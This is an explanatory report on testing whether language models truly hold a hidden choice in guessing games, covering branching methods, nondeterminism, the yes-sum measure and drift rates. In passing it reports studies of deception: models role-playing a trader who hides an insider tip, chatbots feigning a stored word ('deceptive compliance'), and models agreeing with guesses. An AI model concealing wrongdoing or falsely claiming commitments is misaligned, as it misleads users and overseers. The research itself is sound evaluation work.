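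*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) also found that exact repeats at temperature 0 gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. Altering the prompt raised those figures to 57% and 27%, so an accidental change of wording between two branches can cause more variation than the server does. At temperature 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer.

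Rounding is much less likely to change a one-word answer than a 1,000-token essay, because a one-word answer can flip in only one place. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, rounding will almost never reverse them. A flip is more likely when the two probabilities are nearly equal, and *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, traces the variation that remains at temperature 0 to such cases. A model with no hidden number may give "yes" and "no" nearly equal probabilities when asked "Is it odd?", so this problem affects the guessing game more than most tests.

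Greedy decoding is less repeatable when the model uses hidden reasoning. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that greedy outputs change with batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version, most of all in reasoning models. A small rounding difference near the start can change the rest of the reasoning and, with it, the final "yes" or "no".

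### Remedies

The simplest remedy, which works on any service, is to measure the noise before comparing branches. The tester sends one branch many times unchanged and counts how often the reply differs. If the answer to "Is it above 50?" flips in 10% of identical repeats, a single clash between two branches is weak evidence that the hidden choice changed. If it never flips in 100 repeats, the true rate could still be about 3%, but server noise would not explain a clash that recurs every time. Reusing the saved text up to the branching point also helps, because differences can't build up in text that isn't regenerated.

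Many services accept a *seed*, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls the sampling but not differences in rounding and batching. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* accordingly describes returning the same response as only a "best effort". A seed adds little at temperature 0 because there is no random draw to fix.

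On a local model with repeatable arithmetic, the tester can fix the seed and run the game at temperature 1, which keeps the model's own probabilities, and still reproduce every reply. But two branches with the same seed share the same random draw. If a model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" to each of "Is it above 50?" and "Is it 50 or below?", a shared draw tends to produce the same word in both branches, so nearly every seed gives a contradiction. With independent draws, only half would. A tester who wants to know how often users would run into contradictions should give each branch its own seed.

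Some services report the probability of each candidate for the next token, so the tester doesn't need to sample answers. A single request might show that "yes" had a probability of 0.6, whereas estimating that from 200 sampled answers leaves a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The tester should add up the probabilities of variants such as "Yes" and "yes", which are different tokens. The probabilities also reveal changes that don't appear in the text. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats nondeterminism as a shift in the probabilities themselves, whether or not the output token changes. The tester can also use the probabilities to check whether the answers to many questions could all come from one distribution over the numbers, which greedy answers can't show.

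The most thorough remedy is to run an open-weight model on one's own machine. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 Feynman replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the new routines, even after some optimisation, compared with 26 seconds before. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the widely used serving program SGLang adopted this approach, so a tester no longer has to build it. GYROval puts the loss of throughput at roughly a third and notes that hosted services don't guarantee identical replies. Storing or computing the numbers with more digits also makes results more stable. These methods only work on models whose weights are public, and findings about those models may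 not carry over to Claude or GPT-6.

### Which current models accept a temperature

The temperature setting is disappearing from the leading commercial models. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers to remove it from requests to GPT-6 models unless they have turned reasoning off. The same rule covers token probabilities. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so a tester can use these two tools only on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning off.

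Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 return an error if a request sets a temperature other than the default, according to Anthropic's guide. For Claude Fable 5.1, AWS requires a temperature of 1.0 or no value. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, apparently still accepts other values, because an entry for 3 November 2026 in Anthropic's *Release notes* explains what happens to the watermark in its text when a request sets a non-default temperature.

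Other services accept the setting but ignore it, so the tester gets no error as a warning. Schmalbach, a software developer, reports that two Google models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, do this, citing the company's migration guide. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking an economics exam, reports the same of DeepSeek's reasoning model, quoting that company's documentation. How a model handles the setting can also depend on the route the request takes. OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to many providers, ignores a temperature that Anthropic itself would reject, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. The exam study likewise found that such a request to OpenAI's reasoning models fails when sent directly but succeeds through OpenRouter.

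A tester can check whether the temperature setting works by asking for something open-ended, such as a two-sentence story, ten times at temperature 0. If the ten stories are quite different, the service isn't applying the setting. Batching would produce a few versions that share a long opening.

When a model has no working temperature setting, the tester has to use the default, ask every question many times in every branch, and compare how often each answer appears. This takes more queries, but it tests the model at the same setting its users get.

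### What to record

A model's favourite number can change while its name stays the same. Gramener cites an October 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's favourite was 42, but found 47 in April 2024. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers may replace a model without changing its name, and that OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" to help developers notice. The deployment record in *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) is a good one to copy. It gives the model name requested, the name returned, the service address and the three minutes on 1 September 2026 in which all the calls ran. It lists the default decoding settings as unknown because the providers don't disclose them.

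For the guessing game, the record should contain:

- the model name requested and the name returned, any fingerprint, the service or router, and the date and time of each call;
- the exact text up to the branching point, including the system instructions;
- the set of possible objects, whether the model saw it, and the table of facts for scoring, with the date on which the tester fixed it;
- the acknowledgement, and whether the model or the tester wrote it;
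- the permitted answers, and the rule for refusals and other replies;
- the reasoning setting and effort level, whether earlier reasoning stayed available, and any summary the service returned;
- the temperature, seed and other sampling settings, each marked as accepted, rejected, ignored or unknown;
- the number of identical baseline repeats and how many of them differed;
- the probabilities of "yes" and "no", where the service reports them;
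- for a local model, the version of the weights, the serving software, the chips, the number format and the batch size;
- every reply in full, including errors and retries.

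## Branching the conversation and asking different questions

After saving the opening text, which ends with the model's claim to have chosen, the tester lists questions and works out which objects would make "yes" the right answer to each. For each question, the tester starts a new branch from the saved text, adds only that question and records the reply. The model's input therefore never includes its answers from other branches. In an ordinary game, such as the one in *Multi-Turn Puzzles*, the input includes all the earlier answers, so the model can fit each new one to them.

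To score the branches, the tester starts with the full list of objects and crosses out every object that some answer rules out. Let $D$ be the full list and $Y_q$ the objects for which "yes" is the right answer to question $q$. The objects that fit every answer are

$$F=\bigcap_q A_q,\qquad A_q=\begin{cases}Y_q & \text{if the model says yes,}\\ D\setminus Y_q & \text{if the model says no.}\end{cases}$$

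If $F$ is empty, no object fits all the answers the model would give at that point, so the model is not behaviourally committed to any object there. This assumes that the answers are repeatable, which the tester checks by sending identical branches. If $F$ contains one or more objects, the tester can conclude much less, because one more question might have ruled them all out.

### A worked example

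Suppose a model says it has chosen a number from 1 to 100, and the tester starts six branches of the conversation from that point. The answers below are hypothetical.

| Branch | Question | Invented answer | Numbers that fit this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it above 50? | yes | 51 to 100 |
| 2 | Is it 50 or below? | no | 51 to 100 |
| 3 | Is it a multiple of 3? | yes | 3, 6, 9, …, 99 |
| 4 | Is it above 75? | no | 1 to 75 |
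| 5 | Is it odd? | yes | the odd numbers |
| 6 | Is it even? | yes | the even numbers |

The numbers 51, 57, 63, 69 and 75 are left after five branches. The sixth answer rules out all of them, so the model was not committed to any number when it said it had one.

Branches 5 and 6 ask a question and its negation, as do branches 1 and 2. Pairs like these help detect a model that tends to say yes whatever the question. Without them, such a model can pass because of how the tester happened to word the questions. If the only questions were "Is it above 50?", "Is it odd?" and "Is it a multiple of 3?", a model that always said yes would give answers consistent with 51. In the example, the model answered the first pair correctly, so it doesn't say yes to everything.

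Pairs are also good at catching random answers. A model that answers by coin flip passes one pair half the time and seven pairs once in 128 tries, whatever the range of numbers. It would pass seven single questions about the numbers 1 to 100 78% of the time. Failed pairs also help distinguish random answers from a habit of saying yes. Over many pairs, random answers produce yes to both questions about as often as no to both, while a habit of saying yes produces mostly yes to both.

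A strong tendency to say yes can hide a real choice. A model that would name 57 every time might still say yes to both "Is it odd?" and "Is it even?" One way around this is to ask "Is it odd or even?" in one branch and "Is it even or odd?" in another, and have the model reply with one of the two words. The model may favour whichever word comes first, but comparing the two branches will show this.

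The wording of a question can greatly affect a model's answer. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, had two open-weight models play a stock trader who had acted on a secret tip, and asked them whether they had received inside information. Google's Gemma 4 26B leaned more towards hiding the tip when its fictional manager didn't already know about it. The difference was 59 percentage points when "yes" was the honest answer and 8 points when "no" was. Shkolnikov therefore reports the two kinds of question separately, and anyone testing a model with the guessing game should do the same.

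### Checking that the model can answer the questions

An empty list can also result from a mistake about the object, as when the model mistook its 51 for a prime. Suppose the model in the example had answered "no" in branch 6 and then said in a seventh branch that its number was prime. That would empty the list, since all five remaining numbers are multiples of 3, even if the model reliably settled on 57 and only made an arithmetic mistake.

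The tester can separate the two by counting how many answers the best-fitting number satisfies. Here, 57 fits six of the seven answers, and the one it doesn't fit is to a question that is hard for models. The tester can also run a control by putting "the secret number is 57" into the opening text and asking the same questions in new branches. If the model still says that its number is prime, the tester should drop the question about primes.

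Shkolnikov ran a control of this sort on Gemma and on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. Shkolnikov gave each model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE", though the test program supplied that reply. Separate branches from the saved state then continued with a question about which option the model had chosen. Shkolnikov read the probabilities of the ten possible answers instead of sampling, and found them spread across the options. When the instructions named the secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability. When the models had to report the two-digit value listed under the chosen option, both were right in all 160 cases.

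In another version, Shkolnikov let the software sample a choice and added it to the conversation history. About 99% of later branches followed that choice. These models could therefore keep to a choice once it appeared in their text, so difficulty reading a secret doesn't explain the scattered answers. But the branches asked only for the option itself, so the control doesn't test for mistakes about an object's properties.

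### The first trials

In spring 2023, Fiddler AI, which sells AI monitoring software, described an early branching trial on its blog and called it a "time-travel" game. The blog's author asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, to think of an object, and set a sampling limit called top-p to 0.01. The model then chooses only from the most likely tokens, taking as many as needed to reach 1% of the total probability, which in practice is just one.

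The original game ended with the answer "a computer". Whenever the author went back to an earlier point and asked something else, the object changed. In three other conversations, the author asked for the answer, then went back and guessed it, and was wrong each time. The author shows only selected conversations on the blog and gives no count, but writes that inconsistency was "the rule rather than the exception".

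The author also noticed that the model tended to answer "yes" and used this to steer the game. Asking whether the object could travel between planets, and then whether it was a spacecraft, could turn it into a spacecraft. The model's first "yes" became part of the text, and a second "yes" was consistent with it.

A game with numbers is easier to score. Gunnar Zarncke devised one, which Peter Kuhn described in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. At temperature 0, a model from the company Mistral claimed to have secretly chosen a whole number from 1 to 100. Two conversations were identical up to that claim and differed from the first question on. The model's answers put the number above 50 in one conversation and at 50 or below in the other, so no number fits both.

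The post shows two conversations with Mistral and none with Claude Opus 4.6, though Kuhn says that Claude gave the same result and links to the code. The post doesn't give the number of runs for either model. Two branches are enough to rule out behavioural commitment at one point in one conversation if the answers are repeatable. When a reader objected that temperature 0 doesn't guarantee repeatable answers, Kuhn replied that he had checked Mistral's repeatability with a script. He agreed that a fixed random seed would be better and said he might try it.

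If the two first questions were opposites, Mistral must have answered both with the same word, since only then would its answers contradict each other. A slight bias towards "yes" could be enough to cause this, because greedy decoding turns even a small preference into the same answer every time. The result is still a failure of behavioural commitment, but it doesn't show whether Mistral had no preference for any number or had one that the bias overrode. Testing more pairs of questions, on different properties, would help distinguish these two possibilities.

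Another reader suggested that the model might not have tried, and that the tester should explain the experiment and tell it to concentrate on a particular number while writing its claim. This is worth testing because the wording of the opening can affect the choice. Zarncke suggested in the discussion that the model might keep several numbers open until a question forces it to settle on one, which is close to deferred choice. Kuhn uses the experiment to argue against machine consciousness, which goes beyond the question of whether the model keeps its choice fixed.

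### Hangman and a simulated patient

Baldelli and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, automating the branching and running it on four open-weight models. A program with fixed rules played the guesser, so no person could steer the game. In Hangman, it first told the model to choose an English word privately and to show the pattern of blanks, the guessed letters and the remaining lives after each guess. It then guessed a mix of common and random letters.

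In the other game, the model played a patient with a hidden illness, as it might to help a medical student practise diagnosis. The opening message specified that the illness should be random, realistic and "non-obvious". The program asked yes-or-no questions about symptoms from DDXPlus, a dataset of symptoms and diagnoses.

The program split the conversation after four turns. In the games the paper prints, these are the opening and three guesses or questions. In one branch, the program asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of five others, it asked whether the secret was a particular candidate and required a one-word answer. The revealed secret was one of the five candidates, and the program picked the other four to fit everything the model had said so far. To pass, the model had to say yes to the revealed secret and no to the other four.

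Each model played each game 50 times at temperature 0.3. All four models write hidden reasoning, but the software discarded it after each turn, so they could use only the visible conversation. The table shows the share of games each model passed and the illness it revealed most often.

| Model | Hangman | Patient | Favourite illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 2% | primary biliary cholangitis |
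| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 26% | sarcoidosis |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 12% | Cushing's syndrome |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 14% | sarcoidosis |

The branching point made little difference in the one case tested. GPT-OSS 120B passed 8% to 18% of Hangman games when the conversation split after two, four, six or eight turns.

### How the models failed

Baldelli and colleagues sort the failures into four types:

- *Leakage*: the secret appeared in the visible conversation before anyone asked for it. These games count as failures however the model answered afterwards.
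- *Over-confirmation*: the model said yes to the secret it revealed and also to at least one other candidate.
- *State substitution*: the model denied the secret it revealed and said yes to another candidate.
- *All denial*: the model said no to all five.

The smaller GPT-OSS model mostly denied everything, especially when playing the patient. The larger one also did this as the patient, but in Hangman it often confirmed several words. Qwen3 32B tended to reveal its illness, which Baldelli and colleagues suggest is a side effect of training models to be open and helpful.

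You would expect a model that defers its choice well to deny every candidate. Suppose 100 words still fit the blanks and the model favours none of them. It should then say "yes" to any one word with probability 1%, and a model that does so will deny all five candidates in about 95% of games ($0.99^5\approx0.951$). When the same model has to reveal a word, it will usually name one that it denies in another branch. Hidden reasoning can have the same effect if the model uses it to pick a new word in every branch, because that word will rarely match the candidate in the question.

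Over-confirmation is harder to explain by the model deferring its choice. A model that deferred correctly would seldom say yes to two of 100 equally likely words, so frequent double confirmations suggest that the model tends to agree with the player's guess. The paper describes GPT-OSS 120B as playing along.

Secrecy could explain some of the denials, but not many. The opening message in Hangman tells the model not to hint at the secret, and a model could obey by denying a correct guess. But models that could read their word in private notes got the same instruction, and most of them confirmed the right word far more often.

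### ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

On 25 November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues also tested three commercial chatbots. They asked each one to host Hangman and show the blanks, asked whether the word contained an A, and then asked whether the word was written anywhere in the conversation. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.1, showed five blanks and said there was no A. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed seven and put an A in one of them. When challenged, both said they had no stored word, and ChatGPT said its earlier claim to be thinking of one was role-play.

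These were single conversations without branches, so they don't test commitment. The admissions are weak evidence, because the user's last message included an instruction to "please admit" to not having the word if the model couldn't see it. A model inclined to agree with the user would admit this whether or not it had the word. Gemini 3 is the exception, because its reasoning summaries showed it switching from "GALAXY" to "JUNGLE".

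The paper calls this behaviour "deceptive compliance" because none of the three chatbots said that it lacked a word until the user pressed it. A tester could easily turn the demonstration into a proper test by returning to the moment after the blanks appeared, asking for the word in one branch, and asking about its letters in others.

### What guessing would score

A pass rate of 12% might suggest that the model kept to a word in about one game out of eight. But a model can also pass by luck. Suppose it says yes to each of the five candidates independently with probability $p$. It passes if it says yes to the revealed secret and no to the other four, which has probability

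$$p(1-p)^4.$$

This is highest at $p=0.2$, where it equals $0.2\times0.8^4\approx0.082$, or about 8% of games. A model that says yes half the time passes only 3% of games, and one that says yes 5% of the time passes 4%.

With 50 games per condition, the scores are also imprecise. A score of 12% is 6 games out of 50, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 24%, using the Wilson formula, which works better than the usual one for small counts. The interval includes 8%, so the Hangman scores of GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 235B could be luck. So could every other score in the table except GPT-OSS 120B's score as the patient, which was 13 games out of 50, with an interval of about 16% to 40%. A model that passed 8% of games by chance would do this well less than once in a thousand tries.

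The calculation treats all five candidates alike, which real models don't. Even so, the low scores in seven of the eight conditions are no evidence that the model kept to a secret in even a few games.

### Favourite illnesses

The 26% needs some other explanation than equal guessing, and a favourite illness is a good candidate. Imagine a model that picks an illness afresh in every branch. It picks sarcoidosis half the time and each of the other four candidates 5% of the time. It will reveal sarcoidosis in half of its games, confirm it half the time when asked, and deny all four alternatives with probability $0.95^4\approx0.81$. This gives a pass rate of

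$$0.5\times0.5\times0.81\approx0.20$$

from sarcoidosis alone, with nothing stored at any point. A favourite that came up a little over 56% of the time would bring the rate to 26%.

The revealed secrets partly fit this explanation. Baldelli and colleagues found that GPT-OSS 120B strongly preferred sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that can affect almost any organ. Because its symptoms vary so much, three answers about coughs or swelling rarely rule it out, and the model can return to it in every branch. But five blanks or one wrong answer about a letter is enough to rule out "planet", the model's favourite word in Hangman. This would help explain why the model did better as a patient than as a Hangman host.

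But having a favourite is not enough, because a model also has to recognise it when somebody else names it. GPT-OSS 20B repeatedly named primary biliary cholangitis, a liver disease, when asked to reveal its illness, but it passed only 2% of its games because it usually denied every candidate. Qwen3 235B shared the preference for sarcoidosis and scored 14%, which luck could explain.

Another result in the same paper supports the idea that a model can score well here without a record of the illness it chose. GPT-OSS 120B passed 50% of its patient games with Mem0, a memory system that saves facts from the visible conversation, though Baldelli and colleagues group Mem0 with the systems that do no better than the bare models. They print one sample of Mem0's patient notes, from a game with Qwen3 235B, and its only entry is about not smoking. Notes like that don't record which illness the model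 chose, but they change the text it reads and could make one illness more likely to come up.

The published counts of revealed illnesses are totals for each game and model, so they don't show whether the 13 games that GPT-OSS 120B passed were the ones where it revealed sarcoidosis. A tester could find out by scoring those games separately and asking "Is it sarcoidosis?" in the games where the model revealed something else. If the model often answers yes there too, it is recognising a name it favours. If the passes are spread over many illnesses, each confirmed only in the game where the model revealed it, a single favourite can't explain them, and the tester would have to look for something in each transcript that points the model to a particular illness.

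## Asking about every candidate and adding up the yes answers

A tester who can branch the conversation can ask about every candidate in a small set, so the model doesn't need to reveal its object. Huang and colleagues, whose paper also circulated as *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (2025), did this with the numbers 1 to 10. Each trial follows the fixed request and the scripted reply with a single question, such as "Is the number you're thinking of 7? Answer Yes or No." They asked about each number in 200 separate conversations at temperature 1, calculated how often the model said yes to each, and added the ten frequencies. They call the total Empirical State Mass. A plainer name is the *yes-sum*.

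### Why an honest player scores 1

Suppose a person plays the same game many times and picks a number before hearing each question. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the person picks $i$. An honest player says yes to "Is it $i$?" only when the number is $i$, so the probability of a yes to that question is $p_i$. The player always picks exactly one number, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes}\mid\text{"Is it } i\text{?"})=\sum_{i=1}^{10}p_i=1.$$

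A player who favours some numbers, for example by picking 7 half the time and never picking 1, still has a score of 1. But the player has to pick before hearing the question, because otherwise "Is it 3?" could make them more likely to settle on 3.

In a real test, chance moves the total a little. If the trials are independent, the standard error of the yes-sum over 200 trials per number is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{200}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\sum_i p_i^2}{200}}.$$

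The standard deviation of the total is largest, at about 0.067, when all ten numbers are equally likely. An honest player should therefore score between about 0.87 and 1.13 in at least 95% of tests. This margin is this report's own calculation. Huang and colleagues justify their sample size by showing that the estimated frequency settles after around 150 trials.

### The scores of seventeen models

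Huang and colleagues tested 17 models, all released in 2024 or the first months of 2025. The table leaves out OpenAI's o1-mini.

| Yes-sum | Models |
|---|---|
| 0 | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o (May 2024), GPT-4o (November 2024), GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 72B |
| Above 0, up to 0.21 | QwQ-32B (0.005), o4-mini (0.030), LLaMA 3.3 70B (0.045), o3-mini (0.205) |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | LLaMA 3.1 70B (0.465), DeepSeek-R1 (0.640) |
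| 0.9 to 1.2 | LLaMA 3.1 8B (0.980), GPT-4o (August 2024; 1.085), LLaMA 3.1 405B (1.195) |

In at least one copy of the paper, the value for o1-mini is −0.005. A sum of frequencies can't be negative, so the minus sign is probably a mistake. A value of 0.005 would mean that o1-mini said yes once in 2,000 answers.

Seven models never said yes. Only LLaMA 3.1 8B and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o have totals within the margin for an honest player. LLaMA 3.1 405B's total is almost three standard errors too high. Newer models did no better. The next version of GPT-4o dropped from 1.085 back to 0, and LLaMA 3.3 70B scored lower than LLaMA 3.1 70B.

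If the sum is far from 1, the model can't both have a number and be answering honestly. Huang and colleagues consider two explanations, that the model has no number or that it lies. They favour the first because language models generally follow instructions and don't deliberately deceive. But following instructions could also produce a sum of 0, because the user has told the model not to say the number, and answering yes to the right candidate would reveal it. If the model also denies a number that the tester has written into the opening text, its denials in the original test are little evidence about whether it had a number.

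A model that hasn't chosen a number can also score 0 without concealing anything. For any single candidate, "no" is the better guess because it would be right nine times out of ten. The model's only mistake is answering "no" for all ten, when one answer should be "yes".

The scripted reply gave the reasoning models in the list no chance to write down a number before the question, but they could still pick one in their hidden reasoning afterwards. If a model did that, ignored the candidate in the question and answered honestly, its yes-sum would be near 1 even though it had chosen nothing in advance. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.64 and QwQ-32B 0.005, so either these models didn't pick that way or the question influenced their pick. This inference and the two alternative explanations for a sum of 0 are original to this analysis.

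### The same model with other ranges

GPT-4o's score of 1.085 looks less impressive compared with its scores for other ranges. Huang and colleagues repeated the test on the August 2024 version with ranges of 2 to 40 numbers.

| Numbers in the range | Yes-sum | Average frequency of yes per number | The same average for an honest player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 2.180 | 73% | 33% |
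| 5 | 1.600 | 32% | 20% |
| 7 | 0.920 | 13% | 14% |
| 9 | 2.025 | 23% | 11% |
| 10 | 1.085 | 11% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.080 | 0.4% | 5% |
| 30 | 0 | 0% | 3.3% |
| 40 | 0.005 | 0.01% | 2.5% |

A player who had picked a number and answered honestly would score about 1 in every row. GPT-4o did so in two of the nine rows. Expanding the range from nine numbers to ten cut its score almost in half. With three numbers to choose from, it said yes to each about 73% of the time on average. With two, it always denied both, although one of them had to be right. With 30, none of its 6,000 answers was yes.

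Huang and colleagues describe the pattern as a bias towards "yes" in small ranges, such as those of 3, 5 and 9 numbers, and towards "no" in large ones. GPT-4o should say yes less often as the range grows, because each number is less likely to be the chosen one. But for 20 numbers the average should be 5%, and GPT-4o's was 0.4%. A chance balance between the two biases therefore explains the result for 10 numbers better than GPT-4o choosing a number for that range and almost no other.

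### The preference for 7

In the 1-to-10 game, the models said yes most often to 7. In the larger ranges, GPT-4o rarely said yes, and its few yes answers were often to other numbers ending in 7, such as 17 and 37.

Models show the same preference when someone simply asks them for a random number. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the probabilities that 18 families of open-weight models give to each possible answer. For the range 1 to 10, the most likely answer was 7 in 28 of the 33 combinations of assistant model and prompt format that gave usable results. Ansari could also compare 15 assistants with their base models, and in all 15 pairs the further training made the choice less even.

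People like 7 too. In studies that Ansari cites, 28.4% of 1,770 people chose it when asked for a digit from 0 to 9. The psychologists Kubovy and Psotka suggested that people want their answer to look spontaneous. The endpoints and the midpoint seem too obvious, and of the remaining digits, 7 is the only one that is neither even nor a multiple of 3. Among the ranges that Ansari tested, though, the models' favourite matched the human data only for 1 to 10. For 1 to 100, the most common favourite was 42, and no single number was the favourite in more than 42% of cases for any range above 10.

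A model that would always name 7 could, in principle, pass the yes-sum test by saying yes to 7 and no to every other number. But naming a number and recognising it are different tasks. GPT-OSS 20B kept revealing the same liver disease, yet kept answering no when asked whether that disease was its choice. The seven models with a sum of 0 never said yes to 7, even if they would have named it when asked for their number.

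### A sum of 1 without a stored number

A yes-sum of 1 shows only that the probabilities of yes add up correctly, not that the model chose a number before the question. If a model using deferred choice has no preference among the ten numbers and its probabilities are accurate, it says yes to each 10% of the time, and the frequencies add up to 1. A model that leans towards 7 can get the same total with different frequencies.

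The yes rate for each number is more informative than the sum of the rates. At temperature 1, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o said yes to 7 in 60.5% of trials and to 6 in 20%. Its rates for the other numbers, including 8, added up to the remaining 28 percentage points of the sum.

The spread over 6, 7 and 8 counts against storage, even though the sum is close to 1. A person could normally produce this spread by thinking of 7 in one game and 6 in the next, but GPT-4o received the same text before the question in all 2,000 trials, including the scripted acknowledgement. Any number it stored while processing that text would therefore have been the same in every trial. A model that had stored 7 and read it back reliably would say yes to 7 in every trial and to the other nine numbers in none. Shkolnikov makes the same argument about a model that reveals different numbers after identical text,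 but its application to the yes-sum data is original to this analysis.

The yes-sum doesn't rule out that GPT-4o had stored 7 but was bad at reading it. GPT-4o would then have denied its own number in about 40% of trials and affirmed a wrong one, 6, in 20%. But the open-weight models in Shkolnikov's control put about 99.9% of the probability on a choice they could read in their text, so a stored 7 would have to be much harder to read than a written one. GPT-4o wasn't among those models, and running the same control on it would make the comparison fairer.

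Huang and colleagues propose the yes-sum as a kind of Turing test, in which a total clearly different from 1 means the player is probably a machine. Two of their 17 models would have passed. The test would also be awkward to give to a person, who remembers earlier rounds and may start avoiding numbers that have already come up. Variation between trials would be a useful second measure, because a person's number can change from game to game, while a chat model that really had a number in this set-up would have to give the same one every time.

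The test also covers only questions about specific numbers. A model could answer yes to 7 and no to the other nine numbers in every trial, and still answer in another branch that its number is even. The tester has to add questions about properties of the number to detect this inconsistency.

### What a lower temperature does to the sum

When Huang and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.1, GPT-4o said yes to 7 in 89.5% of trials, and its yes-sum was 0.985. These results look much more like those of a player who has chosen 7. But lowering the temperature can't give the model a chosen number it lacked at temperature 1, because the setting acts only on scores the model has already computed.

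The temperature formula predicts most of the change. A yes with probability 0.605 at temperature 1 rises to about 0.99 at temperature 0.1, and a yes with probability 0.20 falls to about one in a million. The observed yes rate for 7, 89.5%, is lower than predicted, but the 60.5% is an estimate from 200 trials. A true rate of about 55% would explain the difference and is within sampling error.

The other numbers still contributed 0.09 to the sum at temperature 0.1, which is harder to explain. None of them could have had more than 28% at temperature 1, so under the formula their contribution should have almost disappeared. The probabilities behind the answers must have differed between the two experiments, or from one request to the next. Differences between servers are one possible cause. Ansari ran the same open-weight models on two machines with different chips and number formats, and under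 greedy decoding the favourite number differed in 6.4% of the 125 comparisons.

At temperature 0, the model always gives the more likely answer, so each candidate adds either 1 or 0 to the sum. The sum is then the number of candidates that get a yes. The following examples are invented and assume that the model answers only "yes" or "no".

| Invented model | Yes-sum at temperature 1 | Yes-sum with greedy decoding |
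|---|---|---|
| Has stored 7 and always reads it correctly | 1 | 1 |
| No number; says yes to each candidate 10% of the time | 1 | 0 |
| No number; says yes to 7 55% of the time and to each other candidate 5% | 1 | 1 |
| No number; says yes to 7 55% of the time and to each other candidate 45% | 4.6 | 1 |
| No number; says yes to each candidate 60% of the time | 6 | 10 |

The model in the second row defers its choice perfectly, and greedy decoding changes its score from 1 to 0. The fourth model answers yes to almost any candidate nearly half the time, but it gets a perfect score under greedy decoding because only 7 has a probability of yes above 50%. GPT-4o's score of 0.985 at temperature 0.1 is likewise close to a count of the candidates above 50%, and 7 is the only one. The score is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o had chosen 7.

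A greedy sum of 1 means that the model affirms exactly one candidate, which behavioural commitment requires. A sum of 0, or of 2 or more, rules out behavioural commitment at that setting, as long as the answers are repeatable. Temperature 1 is better for testing whether the model is reading back a stored number. At that setting, the third model in the table says yes to 7 only 55% of the time, which shows that it isn't reading one back.

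If a service reports token probabilities, the tester can send each of the ten questions once and add up the ten probabilities of "yes", much as Ansari did for random numbers. This takes ten requests instead of 2,000 and eliminates sampling error. The tester should also check that "yes" and "no" together take up nearly all the probability. Ansari found that in one prompt format, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave a valid number with a probability below 1 in 10,000, and preferences calculated from so small a share would be meaningless.

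## Following the answers through a long game

The branched questions and the yes-sum both test a model at a single moment, usually right after it claims to have chosen. The object could still change later in the game. Testers can watch for this by asking the model after every turn which object it has, while keeping that question out of the game. They can also keep asking ordinary questions in a single conversation until two answers contradict each other.

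### Asking for the object after every turn

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, asked the model about its hidden choice after every turn. In their number game, a model receives ten random numbers between 0 and 99, indexed 0 to 9, and secretly picks one. A second model, the guesser, asks yes-or-no questions about it. The entity game uses ten things instead of numbers, and the instructions list the attributes of each. If the list for a dog doesn't include "pet", the model must say that a dog is not a pet. This rule avoids most disputes about facts.

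After each turn, the test program copies the conversation into a side branch and asks, "What is the specific target's index you selected?" It records the reply and discards the branch, so the question and reply don't appear in the transcript at the next turn. Each index is a single token, so if the service reports token probabilities, the program can also read the probabilities of all ten indices from one request. The opening instructions say that a "SUDO USER" may ask this question, and that the model must then ignore everything else and reply with only the index.

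Luo and colleagues set the answering model's temperature to 0 wherever the service allowed it. The service did not allow this for some reasoning versions, including that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran the guessers at their default temperatures so that the questions would vary.

### Drift rate and KL divergence

The *drift rate* is the number of turns after which the model names a different object from the one it named before, divided by the total number of turns. It looks only at the object the model names. The second measure, the Kullback–Leibler or *KL divergence*, looks at the probabilities of all ten. If $P_t(i)$ is the probability of index $i$ after turn $t$, the divergence for that turn is

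$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_t\,\|\,P_{t-1})=\sum_i P_t(i)\,\ln\frac{P_t(i)}{P_{t-1}(i)}.$$

It is 0 if no probability has changed, and very large if an object that had almost no probability at the previous turn now has a lot.

Here is an invented game of three turns. To keep it short, the model gives all its probability to three of the ten numbers.

| Question and answer | 37 | 73 | 85 | Number named | Changed? | KL divergence |
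|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before the first question) | 40% | 35% | 25% | 37 | | |
| Is it above 50? Yes | 0% | 58% | 42% | 73 | yes | 0.51 |
| Is it a multiple of 5? No | 0% | 100% | 0% | 73 | no | 0.54 |
| Is it above 60? Yes | 0% | 100% | 0% | 73 | no | 0 |

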